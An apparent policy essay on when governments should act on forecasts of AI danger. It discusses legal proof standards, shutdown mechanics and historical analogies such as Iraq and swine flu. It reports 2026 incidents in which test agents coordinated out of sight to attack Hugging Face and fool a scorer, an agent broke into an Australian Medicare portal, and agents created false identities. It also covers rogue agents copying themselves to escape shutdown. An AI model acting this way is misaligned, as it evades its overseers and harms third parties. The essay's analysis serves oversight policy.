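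Rule 702 does not apply to an agency's own deliberations, and a court would normally ask only whether the agency's reasoning was rational, as in *Ethyl*. A forecast could therefore be enough for a regulator to require audits even if it is too speculative for a private plaintiff to win a shutdown.

If the fictional developer's evaluator testified in a private lawsuit, a judge could admit the evidence that research had tripled in speed but exclude the 20% figure. To get that figure admitted, the evaluator would have to explain where each part of it came from and cite some evidence about the developer's models and safeguards, as well as their rate of improvement.

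## Whether waiting costs more than acting too early

A forecast too weak to prove that a catastrophe is coming may still justify action if waiting for better evidence would do more damage than responding to a false alarm. A government that waits might miss its last effective chance to stop a real danger, but if it acts too early it might halt useful research for nothing and then keep powers it no longer needs. The AI incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about the harm done by waiting, while most of the evidence about acting too early comes from wars, emergencies and epidemics.

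### How much warning the 2026 incidents gave

People who favour waiting expect to see danger before it becomes catastrophic. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, using agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

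Warning signs appeared weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, and an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Axios reports that staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided the test could continue. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed something unusual on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and announced its role on 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* summarises a Reuters report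 that Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what its agents had done.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, which was enough time to stop the tests. But the people who saw the early signs did not understand them, and the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board. No one stepped in during the attack either. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

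The Australian government had no warning at all. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails that a minister released to parliament:

- By 12 August, up to 54 days after the breach, OpenAI had found it in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
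- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- The agency's staff saw the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI had sent it.

That makes 92 days in all. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that even then, officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

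Other incidents may have taken longer to become public. Nolan (2026) describes an earlier one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters reported it. The law may not have required OpenAI to say anything. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the July attack probably fell outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

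### Why officials could not simply cut the power

Once a model is out of control, the obvious last resort is to switch off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law.

They describe cutting power from the electricity grid as the last of six steps. Before that, the developer can watch for suspicious behaviour, revoke the agent's access to networks and accounts, or shut the model down. If that fails, the data centre's operator can close the building, and internet companies can disconnect it. Every step has a weakness. For example, an agent may hold passwords nobody knows about, or copies may be running on machines its developer does not control.

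Cutting the power also has weaknesses. Officials may not know where the agent is. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so they would have to search many more sites, which are smaller and less conspicuous. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. The US Energy Department relied on this backup power in July 2026, when it told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could have more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

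Grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that legislators did not imagine a computing facility that could endanger people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but a rogue AI agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

Colgan and colleagues limit their conclusion to moderately dangerous systems on hardware that officials can identify, such as an agent that extorts money from hospitals while feeding its owner false records. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if a system threatened civilisation. And if an agent can move to new machines faster than anyone can find it, cutting the power is unlikely to work whatever the law allows. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should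 decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

Their study covers models in use, not training runs. A known company usually carries out a frontier training run in a few large data centres, and its staff will probably obey an order. Two models went offline within hours in June because Anthropic cooperated. A government that waits for a visible loss of control may therefore face a much harder task than one that acts while the developer can still switch the model off.

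### A rough response time

These facts allow a rough estimate of how long a government would take to stop a danger if it waited to see the danger before acting. The table uses assumed figures where the record has none.

| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer recognises the danger | 9 days (Hugging Face) | 54 days (Medicare) |
| The developer discloses it | 1 day (Hugging Face) | 29 days (Medicare) |
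| The news reaches senior officials | 1 day (assumed) | 9 days (Medicare) |
| Officials prove their case and obtain an order | 1 day (assumed) | 30 days (assumed) |
| The developer complies | 1 day (June export controls) | 7 days (assumed) |
| Outsiders check the result | 6 days | 18 days |
| Total | 19 days | 147 days |

The figures for checking come from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over 18 days.

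Response time starts when the government decides to act, so it covers only the last three stages, which take 8 days in the faster case and 55 in the slower one. The first three stages add between 11 and 92 days, but a government that acts on a published trend can skip most of them. Under the last-chance rule, a state should act once the expected time to danger is no longer than its response time. This leaves out the first three stages, which a government that plans to wait for an incident has to count.

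If officials had learned of the 27 June alert immediately and treated it as an emergency, an 8-day response would have ended on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 55-day response would have ended on 21 August, long after the attack was over.

Both incidents involved the same developer, so the estimate could be well off for others. The slower case is also not the worst possible one, because it assumes that the developer can comply. But companies are trying to respond faster. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the July alert, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would help most if the system correctly identified the danger, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

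### Whether the warnings came in time after all

The same incidents can be read more optimistically. They did little harm. The Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive", according to Fortune. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it three days after the attack ended. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute caught agents creating false identities during its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

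The incidents also led OpenAI and governments to act. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the July attack, delayed some of its training, and apologised to Australians in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Australian government now plans a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, justified these plans even though he considered the direct effects of the breach minor. A CalMatters commentary, *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), recounts that Governor Newsom cited recent incidents when he ordered faster work on independent audits and a verified kill switch. On this view, AI could become safer as aviation did, with investigators learning from near misses, and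 governments would not need to act on forecasts.

This is a fair account of what has happened so far, but it is weaker as a prediction. The harm was small largely because the agents were trying to pass a test or find some statistics. Agents trying to do damage with the same access could have done much more. Other incidents may also remain undiscovered, since OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it went back through old records.

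New rules would shorten only some of the delays. A proposal described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would give American companies seven days to report an incident. If that period had started when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, the government would have heard about it by 19 August instead of 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Australia does not expect to legislate until 2027. The fictional developer gains one step in capability every four months, so its models would advance by three-quarters of a step in the 92 days that the news took to reach the prime minister's office.

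PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that officials had good procedures for malicious attacks but not for a novel incident like this one. It recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting within a fixed time. Near misses are useful if there is time to fix what each one exposed before the next model arrives.

### Mistaken forecasts and lasting emergencies

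The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly early action can go wrong. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President George W. Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and their leader, Hans Blix, said in March 2003 that they needed some months to finish. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks.

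The inspectors the American government sent to Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. About 4,500 American soldiers died in the war, and the Iraq Body Count project has documented roughly 200,000 violent civilian deaths.

In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements about Iraq's weapons. This was partly because they had made the opposite mistake before 1991, when they underestimated the secret nuclear programme that Iraq pursued after Israel bombed Osirak. They did not want to be fooled again, so they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. AI evaluators could reason the same way. Some models do recognise when someone is testing them, but an evaluator who interprets every good result as deception can never learn that a model is safe.

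An AI shutdown would not kill people in the way an invasion does, so the comparison with Iraq is a poor guide to how much harm a premature shutdown would do. The Iraq case does support finishing an inspection already under way when the only reason for haste is a forecast.

Emergency powers can also outlast the danger. The Congressional Research Service counted 59 national emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act by July 2020, 33 of them still in force. It found that they typically last nearly a decade. President Carter declared the first in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency for more than 45 years.

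These figures give some support to Frazier's warning that emergency rule over AI could become normal. They show that annual renewal is a weak check when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. They do not prove that presidents abused the powers, because most of the emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments and groups, and the disputes behind them have often lasted as long as the emergencies.

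Research on the Covid pandemic separates the value of acting early from the value of wide powers. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman (2020) used a model to estimate that more than 30,000 fewer people would have died by early May 2020 if Americans had adopted the same restrictions one week sooner. Infections were doubling every few days, so even a short delay led to many more deaths. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) compared 144 countries and found that governments which violated democratic standards in their response did not have lower death rates. In 2022, Hungary's government replaced its Covid emergency with one over the war in Ukraine and continued to rule by decree.

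Together, these studies favour early measures with narrow powers, but an epidemic is more predictable than AI takeoff. By March 2020, hospitals in northern Italy were already full, and doctors knew how the virus spread.

### What a needless AI shutdown would cost

The most direct harm from a pause is the loss of what the research would have produced. Most benefits would only arrive later, but that delay matters to people who need them now. If a model would have helped to find a medicine that saves 10,000 lives a year, a six-month pause would lead to about 5,000 more deaths, even if researchers found the same medicine later.

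A shutdown might also let a more dangerous rival take the developer's place. Suppose that stopping the fictional developer, whose work carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, leaves a 70% chance that a less careful company builds the same kind of model. If that company's work carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is 0.70 × 30%, or 21%. The order would then have cost a great deal and slightly raised the risk. If the rival had only a 30% chance of building the model, the risk would fall to 9%. A government therefore needs evidence about rivals as well as about the developer it wants to stop.

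The third harm of acting too early is that people may ignore the next warning. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Forecasters there issue many warnings every year, so residents can judge their record, whereas a single mistaken AI shutdown might shape opinion for years.

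Even good forecasts do not remove this problem. When an evaluator correctly puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, no catastrophe will follow four times out of five. A government that ordered a shutdown each time would be wrong in most cases, even if the policy was worthwhile, and its critics would have many examples to cite. Officials could protect their credibility somewhat by publishing the probability when they act, so that the public does not mistake a precaution for a prediction.

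### When successful prevention removes the evidence

Often nobody will be able to tell whether a shutdown was needed. In *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, Slate (2023) points out that older theories of emergency government justify drastic action after the fact. A leader breaks the normal rules, and the public approves once it sees the danger that made this necessary. But if a government acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster, the public never sees the danger that was supposed to justify its actions.

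Governments and companies are thought to have spent at least $300 billion fixing the Year 2000 problem in their computers, and little went wrong when the date came. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, while the engineers thought they had prevented it. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary.

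The paradox helps officials who act needlessly as much as it hurts those who act wisely, since both can point to a disaster that did not occur. In the fictional case, the developer's work starts with a 20% chance of leading to a catastrophe, and a tenth of that, or 2%, is the chance of one after 27 months. If nobody stops the developer and 27 months pass without a catastrophe, only that 2% and the original 80% chance of no catastrophe remain, so the new estimate is 2 / (2 + 80), or about 2.4%. If the government stops the developer on the first day and the order works, everyone would expect 27 quiet months whether or not the work would have led to a catastrophe. The estimate therefore stays at 20%, and the quiet months don't show whether the shutdown was needed.

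Slate draws on the Talmud's discussion of how to preclude a civilisation-scale catastrophe for a theory of how governments can act legitimately on foresight. AI also allows a practical remedy, because a shutdown does not have to destroy the evidence. OpenAI still has the weights of the model it locked away after the July attack. If a government stopped a training run, independent testers could examine the unfinished model in isolation and report whether it tried to evade control. Good results would be a reason to lift the order, and bad results would give the public evidence beyond a forecast. The tests would be less informative if the danger lay in a model that nobody had built yet.

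### How reversibility changes the proof required

The two kinds of error would be easier to compare if a government could readily correct one of them. A pause in training is largely reversible. The developer can save the model and later continue from the same point, although it loses time, may lose staff, and could go bankrupt if the pause is long. Anthropic could offer its two models again once the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. Deleting a model's weights is much harder to undo, and nobody could have undone the invasion of Iraq.

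Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the probability p and size H of a harm against the cost C of preventing it, can include this difference. If e is the share of the danger that an order would remove, the order is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C

or, put another way, if p is greater than C / (e × H). Suppose the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A 30-day pause for testing costs 2 units and removes a fifth of the danger, because testers sometimes find a fault that the developer can fix. It is worthwhile if the probability exceeds 2 / 200, or 1%. A permanent ban removes nine-tenths of the danger but costs 300 units, so it needs a probability above 300 / 900, or 33%. The evaluator's 20% would justify the pause but not the ban. The numbers are invented, but a cheap measure that can be lifted will usually require much weaker evidence than an expensive one that cannot, even when it is also less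 effective.

A pause also leaves the government free to order a ban later if the tests go badly. American officials gave up this flexibility in 1976, after a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Fearing a pandemic, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in about one in 100,000 recipients. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. Officials could have stored it and waited to see whether the disease spread.

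Criminal law already requires stronger proof for more severe measures. An American police officer may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause for an arrest, and a jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt before a judge can send the person to prison. A statute on AI could let officials pause a training run for 30 days on credible evidence of danger, but require them to show that the danger is likely before extending the pause for many months. It could require clear and convincing proof before they close a company or destroy a model.

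The first of two objections is that a reversible measure can become permanent in practice, as the emergency over Iran did. A thirty-day order renewed twenty times would harm the developer about as much as an outright ban on the model, since rivals would have overtaken it long before the order ended. The standard of proof should therefore rise with each renewal. The calculation for the 27 quiet months suggests that officials should also have to produce new test results to renew an order, rather than rely on the original forecast.

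The second objection is that the danger might also be irreversible, and might arrive while officials were still trying milder measures. This is a good reason to choose a pause over an inspection when time is short, because an inspection lets the training continue. Because no order can call back a model's weights once a company has published them, the government could also reasonably stop a publication on weaker evidence than it would need to stop research, and ask the company to show first that the model is safe.
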